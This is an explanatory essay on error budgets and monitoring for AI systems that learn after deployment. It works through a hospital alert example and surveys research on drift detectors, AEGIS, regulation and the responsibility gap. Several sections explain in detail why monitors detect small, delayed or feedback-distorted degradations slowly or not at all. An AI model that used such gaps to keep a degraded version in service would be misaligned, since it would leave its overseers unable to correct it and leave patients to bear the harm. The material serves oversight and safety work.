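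The accord covers learning after release only in general terms. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the controls have to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". A model that learned from its users would be in both at once. But as the press described the four layers, none deals specifically with such models, limits how many errors they may make or requires a new audit after an update. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended. If a company's standards allowed a model to change every five hours, the auditor could confirm that the company had followed them without considering whether such frequent changes were wise.

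A company could include an error budget in its January standards, but those terms don't require it to. The government's limits, if it has any, are also secret. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in early August but declined to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged the president to release it.

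### Four standards

A fixed ceiling is the highest risk that anyone may impose, whatever the benefit. The best-known one is in *AMC 25.1309*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems. *AMC 25.1309* limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. Less severe failures may happen more often, with limits of about one in ten million per flight hour for a hazardous failure and one in 100,000 for a major one.

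Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident records of existing aircraft. Those aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. For new aircraft to do no worse, such faults together could cause at most one accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

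Nobody could confirm that rate by watching a system in use, because by the 3/*n* formula for clean runs it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. Regulators don't apply it to software mistakes, because nobody can reliably estimate how many remain. They require more rigorous development where a software fault could do more harm. The best-known fixed limit therefore doesn't cover the kind of error a learning system makes.

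The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published thresholds for a person's yearly risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE meant these figures as guidelines for judgement, not rigid limits.

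Between the upper and lower limits, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), this has meant that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the cost of removing it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that deliberately favours safety.

A third standard requires a new system to be no worse than present practice. A 2022 EU regulation on automated driving applies this standard by suggesting an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accidents involving existing vehicles.

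The last standard, net benefit over time, accepts some harm now if it prevents more later. Kalra and Groves (2017) applied it to self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They compared allowing the cars on the road when the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, partly because the study assumed that cars improve faster when people use them.

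### One update, several verdicts

Suppose an update lowers the alert system's detection rate from 90% to 86%, and the hospital's doctors would catch 85% of cases without the system. With 1,000 cases a year, misses rise from 100 to 140, compared with 150 for the doctors alone. If one miss in ten is fatal, deaths rise from 10 to 14 a year, compared with 15 without the system.

| Standard | What the hospital compares | Result for the 86% version |
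|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of one death per 10,000 patients a year | All deaths from missed cases: 1.4 per 10,000 | Fails |
| Same ceiling | Only the deaths the update adds: 0.4 per 10,000 | Passes |
| As far as reasonably practicable | Cost of going back to the 90% version | Fails, unless the update has a large benefit elsewhere |
| No worse than present practice | The version now in use: 90% | Fails |
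| Same standard | Doctors without the system: 85% | Passes |
| Net benefit over three years | Losses now against a possible later gain | Depends on the forecast |

The ceiling in the table is HSE's limit for the public, which was not written for medicine. If it applied to all deaths from missed cases, both the doctors' own practice and the update would exceed it. Whether the deaths added by the update exceed the limit depends on which patients count as exposed. Among the 1,000 patients who have the condition, the update adds four deaths, a risk of one in 250, which is 40 times the limit. One reason to count all 100,000 patients is that they don't know on arrival whether they have the condition, but averaging the risk over everyone can hide a serious risk to the few people the system is meant to help.

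Reasonable practicability gives a clearer answer, because going back to the old version costs almost nothing. The maker might reply that the update also halves false alarms, from 10,000 a year to 5,000. Suppose the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, about twice the figure HSE used in 2001, and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit. Preventing the four extra deaths would then justify a cost of up to £24 million, so the hospital could justify keeping the update only if avoiding each false alarm were worth more than £4,800. That is implausible if a false alarm leads to a blood test, but less so if false alarms are so frequent that nurses ignore real ones.

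Under the present-practice standard, the result depends on the baseline. When the hospital first installs the system, the alternative is its doctors working alone, so the system should be compared with their 85%. Once the hospital has a version that catches 90%, the alternative to the update is keeping that version, so the update should be compared with 90%. If the doctors remained the baseline, an update could lose the whole improvement from 85% to 90% and still pass. The same could happen if updates were compared only with a poor original version.

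The hospital also has to measure the baseline on current patients. If drift has already lowered the old version's detection rate from 90% to 85%, the 86% update is an improvement and should go ahead. The doctors' unaided detection rate will also fall if they lose practice because they rely on the alerts, and a worse system will then pass the same test. Doctors still examine patients when the system raises no alarm, so the most useful comparison is between what they catch with the old version and what they catch with the new one.

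To apply the net-benefit standard, suppose the update stays at 86% for six months while the system learns, then may reach 93%. The hospital has 20 extra misses in the first six months and, if the improvement arrives, 30 fewer a year afterwards, so it breaks even eight months after the improvement. If the hospital would go back to 90% should the improvement not arrive, the update can be expected to prevent more misses than it causes over three years as long as the chance of reaching 93% is above about 27%. A maker who wants to release the update has a reason to estimate that chance generously, so the forecast should come from someone else, or at least from the record of earlier updates.

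The strongest test for an update compares it with the best version still available and requires the maker to remove harm that is easy to avoid. A fixed ceiling is a useful backup, because a long series of individually reasonable decisions can add up to an unacceptable error rate. Net benefit can justify running an update whose effect is uncertain, but it is a weak reason to keep using one that the maker knows is worse.

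### Who should decide

The maker knows most about the system, including which errors it could prevent cheaply and how much data a narrower margin would require, so there is good reason to let it propose a limit. But it should not approve the limit, because it profits from a loose one and is harmed by few of the errors.

A regulator can compare makers, require the same evidence from each and answer to the public for the result. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values as well as facts, so regulators should give detailed guidance or take part in making them, and affected people should have a meaningful say. But regulators are likely to set limits too strictly where delay does more harm than the update would. People will blame them for deaths from a device they approved, while hardly anyone will notice the 10 cases that the hospital misses during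 a four-month review.

A hospital knows how well its doctors do without an AI system. An alert system that catches 86% of cases may help a small hospital whose doctors catch 75%, but make things worse at one where specialists catch 92%. A hospital with 20 AI devices is also the only body that can easily add up their errors. However, few hospitals are ready to set the limit. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) cites a survey in which 65% of US hospitals used AI in 2023, but reports that most hospitals have no committee to assess it. Hospitals also have a stake in the result, because they pay for the staff time spent on false alarms, while missed cases harm patients.

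The people exposed to the errors have the strongest claim to a say, but existing rules give them very little. Solaiman finds that the rules for AI in health care largely leave out the patient. A hospital can't ask 100,000 people to agree on a margin, and most of them don't yet know they will be patients. But a panel of patients and members of the public could choose between options such as 10 more missed cases a year or 5,000 more false alarms. The panel wouldn't need to know statistics, as long as somebody else works out the consequences honestly.

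These claims allow several bodies to share the work. A regulator could set a public ceiling for each class of harm after hearing from a patient panel, the maker could propose a margin below it, and each hospital could demand a tighter limit. Only the regulator should be able to loosen a limit, because the maker and the hospital would both gain from doing so.

### Consent to a system that changes

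A limit can be reasonable overall and still be unfair to the people who suffer the harm it allows. In medical ethics, patients are normally protected by informed consent, which means they understand the relevant information and agree voluntarily. Solaiman notes that an adaptive device may produce different outputs from those expected at approval, so nobody can tell a patient exactly what it will do. The hospital could still explain that the system learns, how much extra harm the hospital tolerates and what happens to a patient who refuses.

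A patient's refusal of an update means little unless the hospital keeps the old version running. Even then, it protects only the patient who refuses. If the new version raises more false alarms for other patients, the nurses have less time for everyone. Updates can also affect people who never agreed to them, such as a child crossing the road in front of a stopped school bus after Waymo updates its software.

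Research ethics offers a further safeguard. Solaiman cites a UNESCO declaration that puts a person's interests and welfare above the sole interest of science or society. Doctors who run trials usually apply this principle through equipoise, which means they randomly assign patients to different treatments only if experts are genuinely uncertain which is better. An untested update that seems about as good as the old version could meet this condition, but the 86% update could not once the maker knew its detection rate, even if it promised to benefit later patients.

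It's less clear when these rules apply. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that retrains a system to improve its own care could say it isn't doing research, whereas a university that made the same changes for a published study would need an ethics review. The patients face the same risk in both cases, so the purpose of the learning is a poor basis for deciding how much protection they get.

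In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) raised related questions about systems that automatically run experiments on their users. They considered these questions urgent because such systems were reaching services that large populations depend on, including transport and health care. They also warned that the problems of autonomous experimentation can be hard to address with some of the usual remedies. In an ordinary trial, researchers write down the options and how people will be assigned to them, and a review board can read the plan. A bandit algorithm changes the assignment after every result, so a board could approve its rules and limits in advance, but not the choice it would make for any particular patient.

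### Who bears the cost of exploration

In the earlier bandit example, 500 patients received the worse treatment while the system learned, and everyone treated later benefited. Choosing those 500 at random gives each patient in the trial the same chance of the worse treatment, but it does not spread that risk to the patients treated later. Someone who uses a service daily, such as a code editor, may be worse off today and benefit next week, but someone who goes to hospital once with a dangerous condition has no later visit in which to benefit.

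In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues found that the presence of a large group can make a learning algorithm serve a smaller one worse, and proved that, in a certain sense, no algorithm can avoid this.

Pooling data across groups of patients can harm a smaller group. Take UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less. Suppose 99,000 patients can take only treatment A, which succeeds in 90% of cases, and another 1,000 can take either A or B, which succeeds in 80%. If UCB1 used only the results from the 1,000, it would give B to about 250 of them, causing about 25 extra failures. If it pooled everyone's results, A's bonus would soon become small while B's stayed large, so it would give B to nearly all of the 1,000, causing about 100 extra failures.

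The same paper also contains a more hopeful result. Raghavan and colleagues treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and show that a learner can do without it if users differ enough from one another. The learner can then always choose what looks best and still pick up enough information by chance. Its regret grows no faster than about the cube root of the number of decisions, or about 100 over a million decisions if we ignore constants and logarithms. This result depends on a linear relation between a user's features and the outcome, and it may fail for a rare kind of patient who differs from the rest in a way that the data seldom show.

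Later work examined how to share the burden of exploration. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, showed that a learner who watches another explore can keep its total regret below a fixed amount, while the regret of a learner on its own keeps growing. Hospitals that wait for others to try an update first are in a similar position to the learner who watches. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, proved that policies minimising total regret can be arbitrarily unfair to some groups. They proposed using a bargaining rule to divide the reduction in regret that comes from shared learning, and found that the loss in overall performance was limited.

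These results concern algorithms that explore deliberately, and many medical systems don't. But a bad update can still harm one group far more than others, and a total limit won't prevent that. If 20 of the hospital's 1,000 patients with the condition also have kidney disease, all 10 extra misses could fall on them, and the system would miss at least half the group while staying within its budget. The hospital needs a separate limit for any group it has reason to worry about. In a staged release, the maker could also rotate which hospital gets each update first. With 100 hospitals and weekly updates, each would go first about once every two years.

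### Whether stating a number licenses harm

Some people object to writing down any acceptable number of injuries because people with an allowance tend to use it, as Google's error budgets encourage developers to do. If, by November, the alert system's maker had caused only two of the 10 extra misses it was allowed, it could release an update it had doubts about in December and expect to stay within the limit. A published figure might also make it seem that the hospital had approved deaths in advance.

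Every system has a limit of some kind, whether or not anybody states it. A maker could choose a 10-point margin like the one for Fibresolve without ever writing down that it would allow about 10 extra deaths a year at the hospital. If rules forbid the calculation, makers may still do it, but where patients and regulators can't examine the result, as with the consultants who told device makers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

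The case for stating the number is stronger here, provided that the limit marks where updates must stop and doesn't entitle the maker to cause harm up to that point. Under the UK's approach, even a risk below the ceiling must be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The maker in December could not then rely on the eight misses it had left. It would have to show that the doubtful update was worth its risk and that the burden of more testing would far outweigh the harm the testing could prevent.

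## Whether monitoring can find harm before the budget is spent

A limit can stop updates only if somebody notices that the system has reached it. Until then, the harm keeps growing:

$$\text{extra harm}=\text{excess error rate}\times\text{uses per week}\times\text{weeks to detect and respond}$$

Suppose an update lowers the alert system's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The hospital sees about 19 patients with the condition each week, so it misses about one extra patient a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, it needs

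$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times 0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.85\times 0.15}}{0.90-0.85}\right)^2\approx 252$$

patients with a confirmed diagnosis, including those the system missed. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Collecting 252 patients takes three months. By then the system has missed about 13 extra patients, and the budget of 10 is gone.

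| Sensitivity after the update | Patients needed | Time at one hospital | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 1 week | 4 |
| 80% | 69 | 3.6 weeks | 7 |
| 85% | 252 | 3 months | 13 |
| 89% | about 5,700 | 5.7 years | 57 |

Small faults do more harm than large ones before anyone finds them, because the number of patients needed to detect a fault grows faster than the error rate shrinks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a similar relation for tests that run continuously, where smaller rises in errors take longer to detect on average. A fall to 89% would use up the hospital's whole budget every year, and the test would probably take nearly six years to detect it.

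The hospital can't solve this by counting misses. It expects 100 a year from the original system, but the number varies by chance, and a system that hadn't deteriorated would miss 110 or more in about one year in six.

### Pooling hospitals and comparing versions

Even after the hospital has collected enough cases, it misses about seven more patients if diagnoses take six weeks to confirm and the maker needs another week to restore the old version. The maker could get 252 patients' results in about a day by pooling data from 100 such hospitals.

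| Extra misses while the maker is | One hospital | 100 hospitals together |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 252 patients | 13 | 13 |
| Waiting six weeks for diagnoses | 6 | 577 |
| Taking a week to restore the old version | 1 | 96 |
| Total per hospital | 19 | 7 |

Pooling brings the harm within each hospital's budget. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from slow diagnoses and a slow response, so the maker should now work on reducing those delays. A better statistical test would hardly help. But pooling works only for a fault that all the hospitals share. If the system declines at one hospital because its patients have changed, data from the other 99 will obscure the decline.

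A single hospital can save time by running the old version silently alongside the new one. The betting test described earlier works here with the bets reversed, so that the gambler wins when the old version was right and the new one wrong. If the update only causes the system to miss 5% of patients with the condition whom the old version would have caught, eight disagreements are enough for an alarm, which takes about eight weeks plus the wait for diagnoses. If the new version misses 7.5% whom the old one would have caught but catches 2.5% whom the old one would have missed, the test needs roughly 23 disagreements, or 12 weeks. By then the new version has missed about 17 patients whom the old one would have caught. This comparison can't detect drift, which may affect both versions alike, but it suits an error budget that covers only harm from updates.

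### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a monitor for people who want to check a model constantly. It uses labelled cases from before deployment to calculate an upper bound, *U*, on the model's original error rate. As new outcomes arrive, it calculates a lower bound, *L_t*, on the average error rate since deployment. It raises the alarm when

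$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

where ε is the increase the user will tolerate. If both bounds are correct, the error rate must really have risen by more than ε. The designer chooses the chance that *U* is wrong and the chance that *L_t* is ever wrong, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two.

The method requires a measure of error with a fixed range and true outcomes for at least some cases, though these may arrive late. The cases must be independent, but their character may change over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on an image classifier that gives a set of possible labels, which should include the right one at least 90% of the time. They added three levels of fog to the images and tolerated a drop of five percentage points in that rate. Only the densest fog consistently did enough damage to set off the alarm. The lighter fog was plainly visible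 but did little harm.

This guarantee against false alarms would delay detection at the hospital. In one of the simulations, 1,000 labelled cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the original error rate. If the hospital's estimate were equally uncertain, the alarm could go off only once the lower bound on the miss rate passed 12.5%, even with no tolerance. If sensitivity fell to 85%, an ordinary 97.5% bound would need about 780 patients to have an even chance of passing 12.5%, and by then the system would have missed 39 extra patients. A bound that allows constant checking would need more patients.

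Averaging over the whole deployment also hides recent changes. If the system ran at 90% for a year and then fell to 85%, its average three months later would still be 89%. The maker could restart the monitor after each update, but every restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

### Separating harmful from harmless change

A quicker approach is to look for any change in how well the predictions fit the outcomes. The monitor scores each new case by how badly the prediction fitted, then ranks that score among those of reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that some ranks will turn up too often, and the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's fortune has grown, say, a hundredfold. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%. Statisticians call this fortune a conformal test martingale.

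This monitor would also react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. Young adults were well represented in its training data and are easier to predict, so no alarm is needed. The paper's method gives young reference patients more weight until the reference group resembles the current one. It raises an alarm only if the scores still don't fit, either because the same kind of patient now has different outcomes or because the new patients are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work. A second monitor, which looks only at the inputs, helps distinguish these causes.

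Prinster and colleagues tested this on data from a US survey of medical spending, after changing the relation between people's characteristics and the outcome. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, their method needed an average of 116 cases to detect the change, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's needed 537. On two other datasets, the averages were 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. The version without weights was about as fast, so the benefit of weighting is fewer needless alarms.

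The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are right. The general theory also assumes that, once the values of earlier cases are known, each new case is independent of the order in which they arrived. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of earlier versions of the paper, but their correction doesn't affect the experiments.

The rank-based monitor is faster partly because its task is easier. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor tests for a rise in errors, whereas a rank-based monitor may also react to a change that leaves the number of errors the same. Its alarm can therefore alert the hospital to investigate, but can't show how much of the error budget is left.

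### Using fewer confirmed outcomes

Every method so far needs true outcomes, which are often scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number required by having a second model guess the outcomes that are unknown. Suppose the second model checks 1,500 cases with unknown outcomes and estimates that the deployed model got 12% wrong. On 100 other cases with known outcomes, it estimates an error rate of 11% when the true rate is 15%. The monitor adds this four-point difference to the 12% estimate and gets 16%.

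The correction removes the second model's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms holds even if that model is poor. But the confirmed cases must be a random sample of current cases, which a hospital doesn't have if it mostly tests patients the system has flagged.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images and gave the monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels, so it cut the delay by a fifth. A monitor with no true labels never raised the alarm during the test. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is much higher than a hospital would probably want. Lowering that chance would lengthen the delays.

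The gain was smaller with a language model that answered questions. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. Using a better second model to guess the outcomes helped. The average time to an alarm was 450 steps with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a small open model. Predicted outcomes can shorten the wait, but most of the delay remained in these tests.

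### Keeping one alarm through many updates

A system that keeps learning is also harder to monitor, because each update replaces the model the monitor was tracking. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) present a way to keep one monitor running through any number of updates without restarting it. They studied a service that answers each question with a set of candidate answers, and they counted a miss when the set left out the right one.

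The operator first chooses the new version and only then draws fresh labelled questions to test it. The test produces an allowance, *b*, which is an upper bound on the new version's miss rate. Every test uses up part of a single budget for wrong allowances, even if the operator then rejects the version. The monitor bets that misses exceed the current allowance, and updates the gambler's money after each question:

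$$E_t=E_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(M_t-b_t)\big)$$

*M_t* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ_t is the stake, which the monitor sets before the question arrives. The money carries over from one version to the next. The chance of a false alarm at any point in the deployment is at most the budget for wrong allowances plus the budget for unlucky bets.

Dubey and Huo replayed stored results from a language model with a total false-alarm budget of 5%. All 210 runs with a harmful change set off the alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change did. They also simulated a switch to a worse model. When they set the new model's threshold with fresh data, it missed 8.9% of answers, within the 10% target, but when they reused the old model's scores, it missed 15.4%.

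This is the closest match to what a learning system needs, but the hospital would struggle to use it. The hospital would take five years to see 5,000 patients with the condition. A test on 100 fresh cases with a 10% target can also allow a miss rate of up to 17.5%, so a rise from 10% to 15% wouldn't count as a breach. And the hospital needs more than five weeks to find 100 such patients, so it couldn't test weekly updates this way without cases from elsewhere.

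### Outcomes that arrive late or never

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), notes that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is in use, so operators commonly watch for changes in its inputs or predictions instead. These changes can be detected quickly, but a shift in the inputs may be harmless, and a bad update can do a great deal of harm without changing the inputs.

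Late outcomes can also make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 85% and the hospital reviews the last four weeks. Of about 77 patients with the condition, the system caught 65 and missed 12. Doctors confirm the flagged cases within days, but so far have diagnosed only three of the missed ones. The hospital would therefore calculate sensitivity as 65 of 68, or 96%.

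The remedy is to judge every case after the same waiting period. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) takes this approach for monitors whose requirements change over time. In its clinical alarm example, staff must record a response within a set time after a patient's oxygen level falls. The monitor counts a case only when it can determine the outcome. It judges each case by the version of the rule in force when the case arose, so later changes don't affect the result. For the hospital, a fixed wait removes the false improvement but lengthens the delay.

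Lanotte also recommends a separate check for any protected class of cases, but such checks are slow for small groups. If the hospital sees 20 patients a year who have both the condition and kidney disease, the ordinary test would take more than 12 years to detect a five-point fall among them.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

When a system helps prevent the harm it predicts, the recorded outcomes can make it look less accurate than it is. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, so that doctors can treat them first. If 1,000 patients a year would deteriorate without treatment and the model flags 900 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. But if treatment saves half of those 900, the records will contain 450 flagged patients who deteriorated, 450 apparent false alarms, and 100 patients whom the model missed. Its sensitivity will then appear to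 be 450 out of 550, or 82%.

Now suppose the doctors get better and save two-thirds of the flagged patients. The apparent sensitivity falls to 300 out of 400, or 75%, although the model hasn't changed. A monitor that relied on these records could raise an alarm because care had improved.

Running the old version silently doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison favours whichever version the doctors can't see. Doctors treat the patients whom only the new version flags, so many of those alerts look false when the patients don't deteriorate. Patients whom only the old version flags get no early treatment, so more of them deteriorate and its alerts look correct.

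The hospital can avoid much of this bias by judging the system on something that treatment hasn't yet affected, such as a blood test taken at the time of the alert. If no such test exists, the hospital could withhold alerts from a random sample of patients and see what happens to them. That would give data free of this bias, but it would be hard to justify once doctors believed the alerts saved lives.

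### How retraining can amplify the errors

These distortions do more damage when the maker also trains on the records. In the feedback loop described earlier, doctors eventually diagnose only 40% of the patients the alert system misses, and the records list the other 60% as healthy. Suppose that for every ten patients wrongly listed as healthy, the next version misses one more. Each retraining then raises the number of misses by 6%, which is a tenth of that 60%.

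| | Before retraining | After 12 retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 patients with the condition | 100 | 201 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 96% | 91% |

The 6% is an assumption, and a real system might amplify its errors more slowly or not at all. But the example shows why a monitor can fail when it uses the same records as the training. After twelve retrainings the system misses twice as many patients, yet it still appears better than the 90% the maker promised. True sensitivity also falls twice as much as the records show. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients breaks the loop only if both the monitor and the training use the results.

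### What regulators can see

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Babic and colleagues examined those for AI devices from 2010 to 2023, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). They found 943 reports covering 823 devices, and judged the reporting system "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of such devices. One reason is that a gradual decline doesn't count as an adverse event. A doctor at the hospital might report one missed patient, but the AI has always missed about two a week, so no single case would show that the number had risen to three.

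On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the agency's questions, which included what should trigger a response and what the response should be. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA's August 2026 request for comments on generative AI devices has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

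Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has also signed a contract for infrastructure to monitor AI devices in use, apparently with the patient-safety organisation ECRI. According to Yesil, more than 1,600 devices are authorised, and regulators have had no central way to track them after release. A national system could pool results from many hospitals, which would save the most time. How much it helps will depend on whether it collects confirmed diagnoses, including those of patients the devices missed, or only complaints.

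Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. This monitoring could reveal a gradual decline, but the article sets no error rate at which the provider must act. Article 73, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if somebody has died. These deadlines help little if nobody connects an incident, such as a late diagnosis, with an earlier update to the system.

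For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while the Medical Device Regulation covers injuries. The Act's high-risk rules won't apply to these devices until August 2028. The device regulation already has a rule better suited to gradual decline, Article 88, which requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Makers still have to collect enough cases to establish significance, so the delays calculated above apply too.

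### AEGIS

Neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to turn such rules into software. Each time a maker retrains a model, AEGIS decides whether to approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it to clinicians for review or reject it. It separately decides whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use. If AEGIS rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the current one, the maker knows it has no safe version to release and may have to withdraw the system.

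AEGIS was first tested on a sepsis model over 11 rounds of training. In the first six, which used ordinary data from one hospital, AEGIS approved every version. The other five were designed to provoke particular decisions. One version had a sensitivity of 70.2%, above the fixed minimum but 2.1 points below the original, and AEGIS sent it for review. When the data were corrupted so badly that sensitivity fell to 42.8%, AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the current one.

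These rounds show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. In the round after the review, AEGIS approved a version with an even lower sensitivity of 69.7%. The comparison with the original would have sent that version to review too, but AEGIS appears to be designed to disregard the comparison when the alarm is on.

A second test is better evidence about detection because it used real differences between two hospitals. AEGIS compared batches of patients with a reference group from the first hospital. It raised no false alarms for batches from the first hospital. For batches from the other hospital, it detected the difference in none of the 100-patient batches, 11% of the 200-patient batches, and all of the 500-patient batches. The example hospital sees 500 patients in about two days and wouldn't have to wait for diagnoses, so it could run this check quickly.

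However, the check uses only the inputs, so it can detect when a hospital's patients differ from those the model was trained on, but not when an update makes the model worse on the same patients. To catch such updates, AEGIS relies on performance tests with trusted labels, so it has the same problems with late and distorted outcomes as other monitors.

Afdideh and colleagues also applied AEGIS to software that outlines brain tumours on scans, using 2,601 cases from before and after treatment. AEGIS scored each version of the software from 0 to 1 by how closely its outlines matched the reference outlines. In the eleventh retraining, the new version scored 0.93 on the latest batch but only 0.71 on a fixed test set, where the last approved version had scored 0.74, so AEGIS rejected it. This rule protects patients like those in the fixed set, but it could block an update that the hospital's current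 patients need if its patient population has changed permanently.

Both tests were retrospective, and the thresholds were only illustrations. AEGIS makes each decision from current performance and drift, without keeping a running total of harm. A maker would have to add that total to use AEGIS with an error budget. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system that continually estimates risk and adjusts the AI system to keep it within a risk budget. The paper derives limits on detection delay and false alarms, but these depend on the assumptions of its risk model. The system also infers risk from behaviour rather than observing harm directly.

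### Harm that comes before the alarm

Even a perfect record of outcomes can't reveal the first harm before it happens. Suppose an update causes the alert system to miss the five patients a year who have the rare, deadly form of the condition. The comparison that needs eight disagreements would raise an alarm after about 19 months, when the system had already missed eight patients. The hospital could set the alarm to go off at the first such miss, but that patient might already be dead. Singh (2026) likewise notes in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that the guarantee a statistical monitor can give doesn't cover irreversible events before an alarm.

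For these errors, the hospital has to act before it knows the outcome. If it keeps the old version running alongside the new one, a doctor could examine every patient on whom the two disagree before that patient goes home. If they disagree on 2% of the hospital's 100,000 patients, the doctor would do about 38 extra examinations a week. The doctor could catch all five patients with the deadly form, provided the old version still detects them and the examination can find what the new version missed.

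## Who answers for harm done while a system learns

Tests and alarms will miss some harm, and an error budget allows a certain amount of it. An injured patient may want an explanation, someone to blame, or compensation. The same person or company isn't always responsible for all three. For example, a company may owe compensation for an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

### The responsibility gap

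Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is the classic argument that sometimes nobody is responsible. It starts from the principle that people answer only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions. The maker of an ordinary machine describes in the manual how it will behave. The operator answers for what happens when the machine works as described, and the maker answers when it doesn't.

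A machine that learns in use fits neither case, because its behaviour depends on experience the maker never saw and the operator can't inspect. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible.

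He also accepts that a system learning by trial and error will make mistakes, and says its creator "must explicitly permit them". He thinks people won't give up these machines and will therefore face more and more harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

One reply is that the maker is responsible for choosing to deploy a system that learns. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but knows it may bite someone. Matthias partly concedes this. He says in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there might have been no safer system to sell. The maker of the hospital's alert system can't make that defence, because it could have kept the last tested version in use.

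The maker also answers for the limits it sets. Matthias dismisses statistics as an answer, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, a given lift may still make a mistake. But a maker that accepts 10 extra missed cases a year can be almost certain that some patients will come to harm. It can be asked why it chose 10 and not five, even though it can't identify those patients.

In 2018, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that responsibility for self-driving cars and military robots should rest with the people who set their goals, monitor them, and can change or stop them. Matthias's objection is that some machines work too fast to supervise, and others, such as a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, work where there are no experts. But a pathologist elsewhere could supervise that system by reviewing a random sample of its diagnoses each week and having it switched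 off if it got worse.

These replies cover most cases, but not all. A maker might deploy a system for good reasons, test it thoroughly and monitor it closely, and a patient could still die from a fault that nobody could have found. Nobody would deserve blame for that death, but someone could still owe compensation, because the law often makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. Matthias's argument is weaker on this point because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

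### Tay and the users who taught it

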